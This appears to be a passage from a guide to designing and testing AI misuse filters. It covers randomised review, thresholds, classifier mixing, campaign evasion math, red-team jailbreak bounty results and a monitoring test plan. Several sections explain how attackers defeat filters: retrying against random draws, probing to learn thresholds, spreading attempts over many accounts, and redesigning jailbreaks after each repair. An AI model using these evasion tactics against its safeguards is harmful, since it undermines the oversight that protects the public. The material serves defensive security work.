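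the sum of p(j) / q(j) over everyone.

The probabilities q(j) must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one person to another can't reduce the sum. Raising q(j) slightly reduces the sum at a rate of p(j)/q(j)², so this rate must be the same for everyone. It follows that q(j) must be proportional to the square root of p(j):

q(j) = √p(j) / (the sum of √p(i) over everyone).

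Someone nine times as likely to be the offender should be checked three times as often. If q(j) equals p(j) instead, every term in the first sum is 1, so the average is N checks, the same as picking people with equal probability.

In an invented example, one of 1,000 accounts belongs to an attacker. There is a 90% chance that the attacker's account is among 100 accounts with high risk scores.

| Review policy | Average reviews if the attacker's account looks risky | Average reviews if it looks ordinary | Overall average |
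|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all accounts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 111 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 200 | 1,800 | 360 |
| Each account once, riskiest first | 51 | 551 | 101 |

Proportional review is slow because it "keeps retesting the same innocent individuals" with high scores (Press, quoted in Schneier, *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening*, 2009). The square-root rule gives the 100 risky accounts half of the reviews instead of 90%.

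Press extended the rule to checks that can miss the offender. If a check recognises person j with probability s(j), the best q(j) is proportional to √(p(j)/s(j)), so people who are harder to recognise need more checks. For example, if reviewers recognise 90% of harmful exchanges in English and 40% in another language, and the two languages carry equal risk, they should sample the second language 1.5 times as often.

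An account can change hands or turn harmful after it has passed a review, so the last row of the table may not be the best choice for an AI company, even though the company can keep records. For a similar reason, Kantor and Roberts doubt that Press's argument applies to stadiums. Anyone there could become a threat at any time, which makes checking the same person again less wasteful.

The rule also assumes that offenders can't change their scores. In the example, an attacker who gets an ordinary-looking account will last for 1,800 reviews on average instead of 200. If attackers can choose freely between the two kinds of account and gain equally from both, the company should review every account equally often, to make attackers' expected gains equal, as it does across routes.

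### Random thresholds

Kantor and Roberts give a hypothetical example of mixing two metal detector settings at a stadium. The sensitive setting detects 95% of threats and takes 10 seconds per visitor, and the quick one detects 75% and takes 6 seconds. The crowd is too large for screening to average more than 8 seconds per visitor. If the stadium assigns each visitor to a setting by coin toss, it detects 85% of threats at an average of 8 seconds. This reduces misses by 40%, from 25% with the quick setting alone to 15%.

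Like the mixed inspection plans at ports, randomly assigning visitors to lanes mainly uses spare capacity. Random assignment matters because visitors who could choose their own lane might avoid the slower, more sensitive one. An AI filter could similarly send a random share of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute, provided that response times don't reveal which requests went there.

Randomising can also change how hard the attacker tries. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) models an attacker guessing passwords on a server. Guessing faster is more useful to the attacker but also looks more suspicious. If the detector has a fixed threshold that the attacker can discover, they guess at a rate just below it.

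Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fixed threshold is 100 guesses per second and the defender lowers it to 40 half the time. An attacker who keeps making 100 guesses per second is now detected half the time. If each guess per second is worth 1 to the attacker and being detected is worth −30, the attack is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 30 = 35 on average. Making 40 guesses per second is always safe and is worth 40, so the attacker slows down even though the threshold is still 100 half the time.

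Lisý and colleagues applied their model to measured detection and false-alarm rates from a real intrusion detection system, with assumed costs for both sides. Across 34 detectors, randomising the threshold cut the defender's expected cost by 5–20% (15% on average) compared with the best fixed threshold, if the defender could commit to the probabilities. Without commitment, the reduction was 0.5–14% (9% on average). Randomising between two thresholds was enough for a substantial reduction. In the main examples, the attacker responded to randomisation by more than halving the strength of the attack.

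These savings are predictions about a rational attacker, and achieving them can require many false alarms. In one solution, the defender spent 13.5% of the time at a threshold that flagged nearly 80% of harmless events, so that threshold alone would flag about 11% of all harmless events. A chatbot meant to refuse only 0.1% of harmless requests can't use such a policy for refusals, but it could occasionally use a low threshold to decide which exchanges get another check.

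Randomising the threshold also reduces detection of attackers who don't adapt. Alternating at random between the high and low thresholds in the report's first detection example would catch 93.5% of harmful requests with a 1.25% false-alarm rate. If the scores follow bell curves, a single threshold with the same false-alarm rate would catch about 95%. The designer has to judge whether making attackers more cautious is worth this loss in detection.

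In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) later derived equilibrium strategies for a related game and found that their final method also amounts to a random threshold, in this case on a specially constructed classifier.

### Random choice among classifiers

Someone who has found an input that gets past one classifier may fail against another. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, worked out when a defender should choose between two classifiers at random. Let Δ be the share of inputs on which they disagree, and let p be the probability of using the first. A targeted attacker tailors an input to one classifier, and this input always gets past it. It also gets past the other with probability 1 − Δ. An attack on the first classifier therefore succeeds with probability

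p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ + pΔ,

and an attack on the second succeeds with probability 1 − pΔ. The attacker picks the larger, so the defender does best to make them equal by choosing p = 1/2. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

The classifiers' accuracy affects this formula only by limiting Δ. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 2% of inputs can disagree on at most 4%, so a targeted attack still succeeds at least 98% of the time. If they disagreed on 60%, it would succeed 70% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend using bad classifiers to increase disagreement. In their tests on Enron emails, choosing between classifiers at random made the spam filter harder to copy, but this advantage faded with more training data because the two classifiers became more alike.

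The defender should usually use the more accurate classifier against indiscriminate attacks, which aren't tailored to either one. Choosing between the classifiers at random doesn't help if an attacker can find an input that gets past both.

Running both classifiers and letting either one block an input will usually catch more attacks than choosing between them at random. If each classifier catches 60% of the inputs that beat the other, an input that beats one gets past both 40% of the time, compared with 70% under random choice. Random choice makes most sense when a company can't accept the extra computing and false alarms that come with running both.

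*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proved a more general result for attackers who make small changes to an input, such as an image. If the attacker is penalised even slightly for unnecessary changes, no fixed classifier and fixed attack are best responses to each other. For any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a lower average error rate when each faces the best attack against it.

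To build such a mixture, the defender finds the best attack on the first classifier and trains a second to withstand it. An attack on one then often fails against the other. In a small example, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier, and seven succeed after it is retrained. With an even mixture, six of the original eight work half the time, two always work, and three new ones work half the time, for an average of 6.5 successful attacks.

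Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture that used its second classifier 20% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, it classified 55% of images correctly under one strong attack, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained to resist attacks. It was slightly less accurate on unaltered images (80% compared with 83%). The test was fairly demanding because the attack accounted for the mixture's probabilities. However, accuracy was averaged over single attempts, and someone attacking an AI filter can often try again.

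### Fresh draws and fixed draws

Suppose a filter picks a classifier at random for each request, and one in ten of its choices would let a particular harmful request through. An attacker who sends the request 20 times succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9^20 = 88%.

A fixed filter using any of the other nine choices would block the request every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues for this reason that designers should avoid randomness when possible, at least when attackers know how the defence works.

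A company can stop simple retries from working by making the random choice once and keeping it. The table assumes that the attacker always sends the same request and that no account is banned.

| When the filter draws | 20 tries from one account | One try from each of 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Afresh for every request | 88% | 88% |
| Once for each account | 10% | 88% |
| Once for everybody | 10% | 10% |

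With one draw per account, an attacker needs ten accounts on average, which comes to $200 at $20 each. A shared jailbreak would also fail on 90% of other people's accounts. With one draw for everybody, opening new accounts doesn't help, but a jailbreak that works for one person works for everyone. Each time the company redraws, attackers get another chance.

Banning an account after three refusals also limits retries. The attacker then has only a 27% chance of success per account, even if each attempt gets a new random draw.

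However, an attacker can study a fixed draw. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) analyses a game in which the defender announces the probabilities, draws a classifier and then reveals it to the person being classified, who adapts to it. Suppose two classifiers are equally likely, and an attacker can beat either one but not both with the same input. An attacker who must choose an input before the draw succeeds half the time, while one who first learns which classifier was drawn always succeeds. A draw should therefore last long enough to make retries useless, but not so long that the attacker can learn it by probing.

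Random review doesn't have this problem, because each retry that produces a harmful exchange adds another chance of detection. If reviews cause no immediate refusal, the attacker also can't tell which exchanges went undetected. This makes random review the safest of the three uses of randomness for a company whose attackers can try repeatedly.

A filter can also keep some of the benefit of several random classifiers without making random decisions. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes making several random draws in advance and always following their majority vote. The paper proves that, with enough draws, the fixed classifier's performance under attack is closely related to that of the random one. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. If each draw independently has a 90% chance of blocking a request, a majority vote of 21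 draws has only about a one-in-a-million chance of letting it through. However, the vote takes 21 times as much computing, and any request it lets through will get through every time.

### When the best probabilities are fragile

A company that randomises has to choose the probabilities, and the best ones in theory can be risky in practice. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that in Stackelberg games whose payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, with probability one, the leader has a single best commitment, which is either pure (not randomised) and stable or mixed and unstable. If it is unstable, the follower has another equally good response that is worse for the leader.

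The basic inspection game shows why. In its first example, the inspector examines exactly 31.25% of users, the break-even rate at which a user does equally well by complying or violating. The inspector loses only the 0.31 spent on examinations if the user complies, but about 75 on average if the user violates, because three quarters of violations succeed and each success does 100 units of harm. The standard solution assumes that an indifferent user will comply.

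Examining 35% of users instead of 31.25% leaves the inspector only 0.04 worse off, and a user who violates then loses 1.2 on average. It would also deter someone whose gain was 11 instead of 10, which the lower rate would not. A company with only rough estimates of its attackers' payoffs should leave a margin like this.

Bulinski and colleagues found that when payoffs vary widely, the gap between the leader's payoffs under the good and bad responses is generally unlikely to be small. In most games, the leader can get as close as desired to the best payoff by slightly adjusting the probabilities. But a very small adjustment won't protect against followers who make small mistakes. Bulinski and colleagues therefore recommend robust methods, which account for any response that is nearly as good for the follower as the best one, but note that these methods don't scale well to large games.

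The result doesn't apply to zero-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. In those games, when the follower is indifferent between choices, the leader is too. AI filters are rarely zero-sum, because refusing a harmless user hurts the company without helping an attacker.

### Fairness, reproducibility and debugging

Random decisions can seem unfair when two people send the same harmless request and only one gets an answer. The simplest remedy is to keep refusals consistent and randomise only the extra checks, so that selected users get the same answers as everyone else. Random selection can also be fairer than personal judgement. Under ARMOR, officers at Los Angeles airport had much less discretion over which cars to search, and airport employees, who were not used to being searched, became more likely to be stopped.

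This benefit depends on properly random selection. Many venues pick every seventh or tenth visitor, and Kantor and Roberts found that staff sometimes skip a person who seems harmless and take the next one instead. One security director said the method had led to "unintentional profiling". A small team can also defeat this method by watching the count. Software should select the cases, and reviewers shouldn't be able to swap them.

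More than half of the experts surveyed considered random extra bag checks important, and a majority thought them feasible, but only 17% had used them. Only one had tried varying detector settings at random. Some directors worried that they couldn't defend a random policy if an attacker got through. A company can answer this concern by documenting the policy beforehand and comparing it with the best fixed policy at the same cost.

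Randomness also makes errors harder to reproduce, because an engineer who reruns a request to investigate a complaint may get a different result. The usual solution is to generate the choices with a pseudorandom algorithm, whose output looks random but depends entirely on a starting number called a seed. If the company keeps the seed secret and records which threshold and classifier it used, engineers can replay a decision while attackers still can't predict it. Anyone who steals the seed can predict the choices, so the company has to protect and replace it like a password.

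Lucas and colleagues report that deterministic defences are easier to evaluate than randomised ones, and that removing randomness doesn't weaken a defence that is truly robust. For example, a filter that draws at random from five thresholds and three classifiers has 15 combinations, and an average over all of them can hide one that lets many attacks through.

Airport equipment presents a similar difficulty, because US certification rules treat each new combination of settings as a new algorithm and require expensive physical tests. Kantor and Roberts propose storing the sensor data and running every algorithm on the same recordings. An AI company can do this cheaply with stored exchanges, but recordings can't show how attackers would adapt. To learn that, testers have to attack the combinations directly, starting with the weakest. If the filter picks a new combination for every request, a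 persistent attacker will eventually meet the weakest one.

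## Estimate how many attacks get through, and test the estimate

A persistent attacker sends many requests from many accounts, so a company can't predict how many attackers will succeed from the miss rate for a single request. The basic inspection game predicts what share of users will attack. The company also needs a campaign evasion rate, the share of attackers who get what they want before they run out of accounts, money or patience.

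### From one attempt to a campaign

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s and gets the account banned with probability b. Otherwise the attacker tries again. Let P be the probability that an account succeeds before it is banned. Then

P = s + (1 − s − b)P, which gives P = s / (s + b).

In tests of the probe-first system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, so s was about 5 in a million. If we assume b is 1%, each account has a 0.05% chance of succeeding, and an attacker needs about 2,000 accounts on average. The table also assumes that each account costs $20.

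| Chance of a ban per attempt | Accounts needed, on average | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 201 | $4,000 |
| 1% | 2,001 | $40,000 |
| 10% | 20,001 | $400,000 |

The attacker makes about 200,000 attempts in every row, because bans don't change s. In this model, bans only force the attacker to get more accounts, so they achieve nothing if accounts are free.

An attacker with n accounts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − P)^n. With a 1% ban rate, that probability is 5% for 100 accounts, 39% for 1,000 and 92% for 5,000. A company that reports an evasion rate therefore has to say whether the rate is per attempt, per account or per campaign, and for a campaign, how large it is.

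"Success" here means finding an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight test questions. Getting one harmful answer is probably easier. Both s and b can change. Attackers raise s as they learn, and they can lower b by probing with milder requests. The company can raise b by linking accounts.

Participants also differed widely in skill, which the average doesn't show. The participant who found the vulnerability took 30 hours, while all participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. At the group's average pace of 114 attempts an hour, 30 hours is about 3,400 attempts. If that reflects the participant's true success rate, s is about 0.03%, and they would lose only about 35 accounts at the same 1% ban rate. Some of the difference may be luck, but a designer worried about skilled attackers should not rely on the figure of 2,000 accounts.

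### When an attack can be reused

Once someone has found a reusable attack, the evasion rate jumps. If the attack works on 75% of requests (six questions in eight) and the ban rate is still 1%, an account gets a harmful answer before it is banned with probability

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.01) = 99%.

An account would get 75 such answers on average before the ban. The filter is the same, but s has risen from 5 in a million to 75% for everyone who has a copy.

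The long-run average then depends on how long each attack keeps working. If attackers take D days on average to find a new attack and the company takes R days to block it, the filter is open R / (D + R) of the time. The next table assumes that D is 60 days and each attacker uses one account.

| Days to repair | Share of time open | Average evasion rate per account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.7% |
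| 7 | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 33% | 33% |

Even when repairs take one day, about 97% of the accounts that get an attack through do so while a reusable attack is in circulation. Halving the repair time reduces the share of time the system is open to a reusable attack exactly as much as doubling the time attackers need to find one.

Repair time includes the time it takes to notice the attack. The random review in the previous section caught 4.5% of harmful exchanges, so it would first catch a new attack after about 22 uses. That takes a few hours if a hundred people each use the attack once a day, but about three weeks if one person keeps it private and uses it once a day. An attack therefore tends to last longer when fewer people share it.

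### Attackers who redesign their attacks

Blocking an attack may lead the attacker to build a variant. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this cycle for regulated firms. A regulator commits to a detection technology, and a firm decides whether to engage in harmful conduct. If the regulator detects and sanctions the conduct, the firm can pay to redesign the violation, and the regulator then has to detect the new version.

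Because sanctions are limited, the game has three possible equilibria in which each side's choice depends only on the current situation:

- The firm complies from the start.
- The firm does harm until the regulator recognises the violation, and then stops.
- The firm redesigns the violation every time.

AI monitoring can lead the firm to stop once the regulator recognises the violation, rather than keep redesigning, but only if the regulator invests above a threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring can increase the regulator's workload without reducing total harm.

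A simpler model, not from their paper and with invented numbers, shows why. An attacker gains $500 for each day that a jailbreak works. The attacker copies the first jailbreak for free. Each time the company blocks one, the attacker loses a $20 account and can spend $4,000 on a new version, which is ready immediately. A new version is worth making if it will last more than about eight days, because (4,000 + 20) / 500 = 8.04.

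| Days until the company blocks an attack | What the attacker does | Attacks blocked per year | Days with a working attack per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Redesigns every time | 12 | 365 |
| 15 | Redesigns every time | 24 | 365 |
| 7 | Uses the free copy, then stops | 1 | 7 |
| 0.02 (half an hour) | Never starts | 0 | 0 |

Moving from 30 days to 15 doubles the company's work and prevents no harm, while moving from 15 to 7 prevents nearly all the harm. A company that judged its filter by the number of attacks blocked would rate the second row best.

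Attackers can use AI too. If it reduced the cost of a new version to $400, the company would have to block each version within about 20 hours to make the attacker stop. Jin and colleagues likewise find that the regulator's threshold rises when the firm can use AI to redesign more cheaply.

A regulator can identify a firm and sanction it repeatedly, which an AI company can't do to most people who attack its filters. The company also faces many attackers with different costs, so faster repair would probably reduce harm gradually instead of at a single threshold. But the model still explains how a company could spend more on repairs for some time and see little benefit.

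Jin and colleagues add that when humans must review what the AI flags, and reviewers are scarce, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. False alarms lengthen the review queue, which can delay repairs as well as honest users, so people may keep using a new attack while it waits for review. By the same queueing formula, if reviewers can handle 500 flags a day, the average time in the queue is 14 minutes when 400 arrive and almost five hours when 495 arrive.

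### What the red teams found

Companies estimate s by hiring or inviting people to attack their filters, a practice called red-teaming. In tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tried to find one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all of them. Language models graded the answers against checklists based on what an unprotected model had said. An answer counted if its score was at least half that of the unprotected model's answer. Anthropic classed an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions. The top reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

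The table adds a 95% interval for each rate, calculated from the published counts.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–21 |
| Probe first, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

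The intervals use the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. For a count of one vulnerability, the interval for the expected number runs from 0.025, which would give a 2.5% chance of finding at least one, to 5.57, which would give a 2.5% chance of finding one or none. Dividing these limits by 198,000 attempts gives 0.1 to 28 per million. For a count of 13, the interval for the expected number is 6.9 to 22.2.

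The first and last systems' intervals overlap over most of their range, but that doesn't prove the rates are equal, so a direct comparison is more useful. The last system received 22% of the attempts on the two systems and had one of their 14 vulnerabilities. If both were equally vulnerable, it would have had one or none about 15% of the time. The counts are consistent with the last system being anywhere from 1.8 times as vulnerable as the first to more than 100 times less vulnerable. They favour an improvement but don't establish one. If Anthropic had tested the last system three times as long and found vulnerabilities at the same rate, three in 594,000 attempts, the 15% would have fallen to about 2%.

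These intervals understate the true uncertainty. Attempts are not independent, because one skilled participant may find several related attacks. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and grading checklists to practise on, and offered larger rewards for attacks that answered every question. These changes probably helped the attackers, in which case the counts understate the improvement. The protected model also differed between some tests.

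Discovery times are also hard to compare. Participants found four attacks that got the first system to answer all eight questions, which they reported took 27 hours each on average. They found one such attack against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one against the last two systems, so the times for those systems are for serious vulnerabilities instead. These took 33 hours on average in the two-stage cascade, and the only one in the probe-first system took 30.

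These averages include only the people who succeeded. Across all participants, the group spent 1,736 hours on the probe-first system per vulnerability found, with a 95% interval from about 310 to 69,000 hours. Participants may also have had limited reason to persist, since even the full $35,000 for the one vulnerability would have come to about $20 for each hour the group worked.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* also reports that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. This matters more than any difference between the rates in the table, because participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on that system without finding an attack that got it to answer every question, even though such attacks existed.

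An earlier test shows that results can depend heavily on when testing stops. In a two-month bounty programme, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers and found no universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic opened an updated version to the public for a week. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their attacks universal and another borderline.

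The 339 participants who passed at least one question held more than 300,000 chats. If these were spread evenly over the week, about 214,000 took place in the first five days. By the rule of three, when N independent attempts produce no successes, the upper 95% limit on the success rate is about 3/N, which here is 14 per million. The rate for the full week was four in 300,000, or 13 per million, so five days without a success were quite compatible with the successes that followed.

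The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

### How much effort experts need

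Government testers report how many hours an expert needs to get past a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that got the first model to answer biological misuse requests. Jailbreaking the second model took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

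The gains were uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and topics other than biology were usually easier to attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. A company that publishes results only for its best category could therefore mislead readers about the whole filter, because attackers can choose which category to target.

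More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them.

Estimates in expert hours can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has automated the search for jailbreaks, the hours the first expert needed are a poor guide to how much effort the next attack will take.

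Different testers can get very different results on the same model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports more than a hundredfold difference in the cost of jailbreaking four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in its tests. But the security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the UK institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

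OpenAI blocked the reported attacks before release, which may explain part of this difference. The institute still expected further testing to uncover similar attacks. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, so even a large automated search can miss attacks that outside experts find.

### Covert tests at airports

Airports have a longer history of testing whether people can get forbidden items past staff on an ordinary day. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests.

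Seventy tests were plenty for that purpose, because the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 88% to 99%. Showing that a filter almost never fails takes far more tests than showing that it usually fails. By the rule of three, 70 tests without a miss would show only that the miss rate was probably below about 4%. Showing that a vulnerability rate is below one in a million would take three million attempts without a success, or about 26,000 hours at the pace of Anthropic's participants.

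In November 2017, ABC News reported that a new round of covert tests had a failure rate of around 80%, according to an unnamed source. The detailed results were classified. Without the number of tests and the methods used, the fall from 96% to about 80% is weak evidence of improvement.

The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2019 that inspectors at the Transportation Security Administration had submitted nine vulnerabilities found in covert tests to a repair process set up in 2015. By September 2018, the agency had formally resolved none of them. A covert test measures the current miss rate, but it lowers that rate only if someone repairs the fault and checks the repair.

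### From effort to expected harm

Hours of effort matter because they may lead people to give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company could turn red-team results into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns people with little expertise and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on a project that could cause large-scale harm.

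The company first measures how long red-teamers need to get different numbers of harmful requests answered. It tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty for each one, rather than banning the accounts, which would leave them less time to search for attacks. A second red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. If a red-teamer spends 30 hours, would have lost 15 accounts, and needs four hours to replace each one, the adjusted time is 90 hours.

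The next step adds this delay to the attacker's project. Let Q be the number of requests an attacker could use per day on an unprotected model, and E(r) the time needed to get r requests past the filter. Clymer and colleagues assume that

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where p_pre and p_post are the chances of success after a given time without and with safeguards. In other words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success later.

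In an invented example, ten people start such a project each year, and those who persist long enough have a 20% chance of success.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 120 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Unprotected model | 30 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Protected model | 90 | 5% | 0.10 |

The unprotected model adds 0.76 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.06. The filter prevents most of the harm even though it only delays people, because few of them would keep going for 90 days. If someone published a universal jailbreak that removed the 60-day delay, the protected model would become as dangerous as the unprotected one.

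That change would take time, because people still have to finish their projects. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak appearing after a model's release. With their example parameters, annual risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level. A company that kept a promise to repair the filter or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. Neither number is a measurement, and the one-month limit is an arbitrary placeholder for the time a company expects to need to respond.

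Like log review, the argument works poorly for harms that need only a few requests or a few days. It also requires test requests that represent the real danger, which are hard to assemble when a topic can lead to harm in many ways. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend cautious assumptions but warn that too much caution could burden companies with false warnings.

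For long projects, the calculation is still more useful than asking whether a jailbreak exists. Two filters may both have universal jailbreaks, but if one takes attackers ten minutes to break and the other takes several weeks, they can differ greatly in how much harm they prevent. That difference lasts only if the attack that took weeks stays private or the company repairs the filter quickly.

### A test plan

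A designer can combine these methods into a plan that begins before release and continues for as long as the filter is in use.

1. **State the claim and the effort budget.** A claim such as "five experts with 500 hours and $20,000 will not find an attack that answers six of these eight questions" can turn out to be false, whereas "the filter is robust" is too vague to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports robustness as a function of the attacker's budget. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the pass rate would be 90% for ten attempts and 37% for 100, so a single figure without a budget means little.

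2. **Use attackers who adapt.** OpenAI's test let automated attackers respond to the model's answers over several turns, and these attackers differed from the ones it had used in training. That test covered only the model, without the production classifiers, so it measured a single stage. Besides attacking the assembled filter, testers should work on its stages one at a time, since the 2025 STACK test found weaknesses that way. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring people with a record of evading safeguards, paying them more when they succeed, and excluding anyone with shares in the company. Testers should be able to buy jailbreaks and search for them online, as real attackers can.

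3. **Test the repairs.** When a tester finds a jailbreak, Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of it and giving them to different testers. This shows whether a repair stops the underlying method or only one wording. The company should also rerun its whole collection of past attacks, because a repair can reopen an old weakness. It should record how long each repair took from the first harmful use, if the logs show it, and not just from the first report.

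4. **Run trials on live traffic.** Running a new classifier in the background, as Anthropic did in December 2025, measures how often it flags ordinary users but not how many attacks it misses. To measure misses, staff can send known attacks from ordinary-looking accounts without warning the reviewers, as in an airport covert test. These attacks also test the routing, the review queue and the bans. If the filter catches all of 300 such attacks, its miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%.

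5. **Keep checking where nothing has gone wrong.** A company that reviews only the topics and accounts that caused trouble before will learn little about the rest. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Dynamic Monitoring*, model an inspector whose choices determine what data it collects, in an environment that changes over time. If the inspector uses past violations only to make the best immediate choice, the historical data turn out to be worthless. An inspector that also checks in order to learn stays vigilant, which lowers the violation rate in equilibrium. Random review of cleared traffic serves this purpose in an AI filter.

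6. **Watch for drift and decide in advance what will trigger a response.** Drift is a gradual change in traffic or attacks that makes an old estimate wrong. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates regulators who adjust their thresholds and audit rates when observed harm rises or when cases cluster close to the threshold. A cluster of requests that score just below a classifier's threshold could likewise mean that attackers have learned where it is.

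The triggers in the next table are invented, and a company would have to set its own from its normal variation.

| Sign of drift | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Covert test attacks get through | 20 or more misses in a week, when 10 is normal | Find the stage that failed and repeat the tests |
| Requests cluster just below the threshold | Twice the usual share for two weeks | Review a sample and change the threshold |
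| Random review finds more harmful exchanges | Three times the usual rate | Look for a shared jailbreak |
| An old attack works again | One confirmed case | Reverse the latest change until it is repaired |
| Testers find attacks faster | Half the previous number of hours | Recalculate the campaign evasion rate and expected harm |
| New variants appear after each repair | Three variants of one attack in a month | Redesign the stage |

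The first trigger shows how to choose such a number. Suppose staff send 1,000 covert test attacks a week and the filter normally misses 1% of them. Chance alone would produce 20 or more misses in about one week in 290, so false alerts would be rare. If the true miss rate doubled, the trigger would have a 53% chance of going off in any given week, and if it tripled, a 98% chance. A lower trigger would detect small changes sooner but would also give staff more false alerts to investigate.

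The last trigger comes from the model of adaptive enforcement. If attackers keep producing new variants after each repair, somewhat faster repairs may add work without reducing harm. The company then needs a change that makes the next variant much harder to find, such as adding a stage that uses different evidence. If it can't make that change before expected harm passes its limit, it should restrict access to the dangerous capability until it can.
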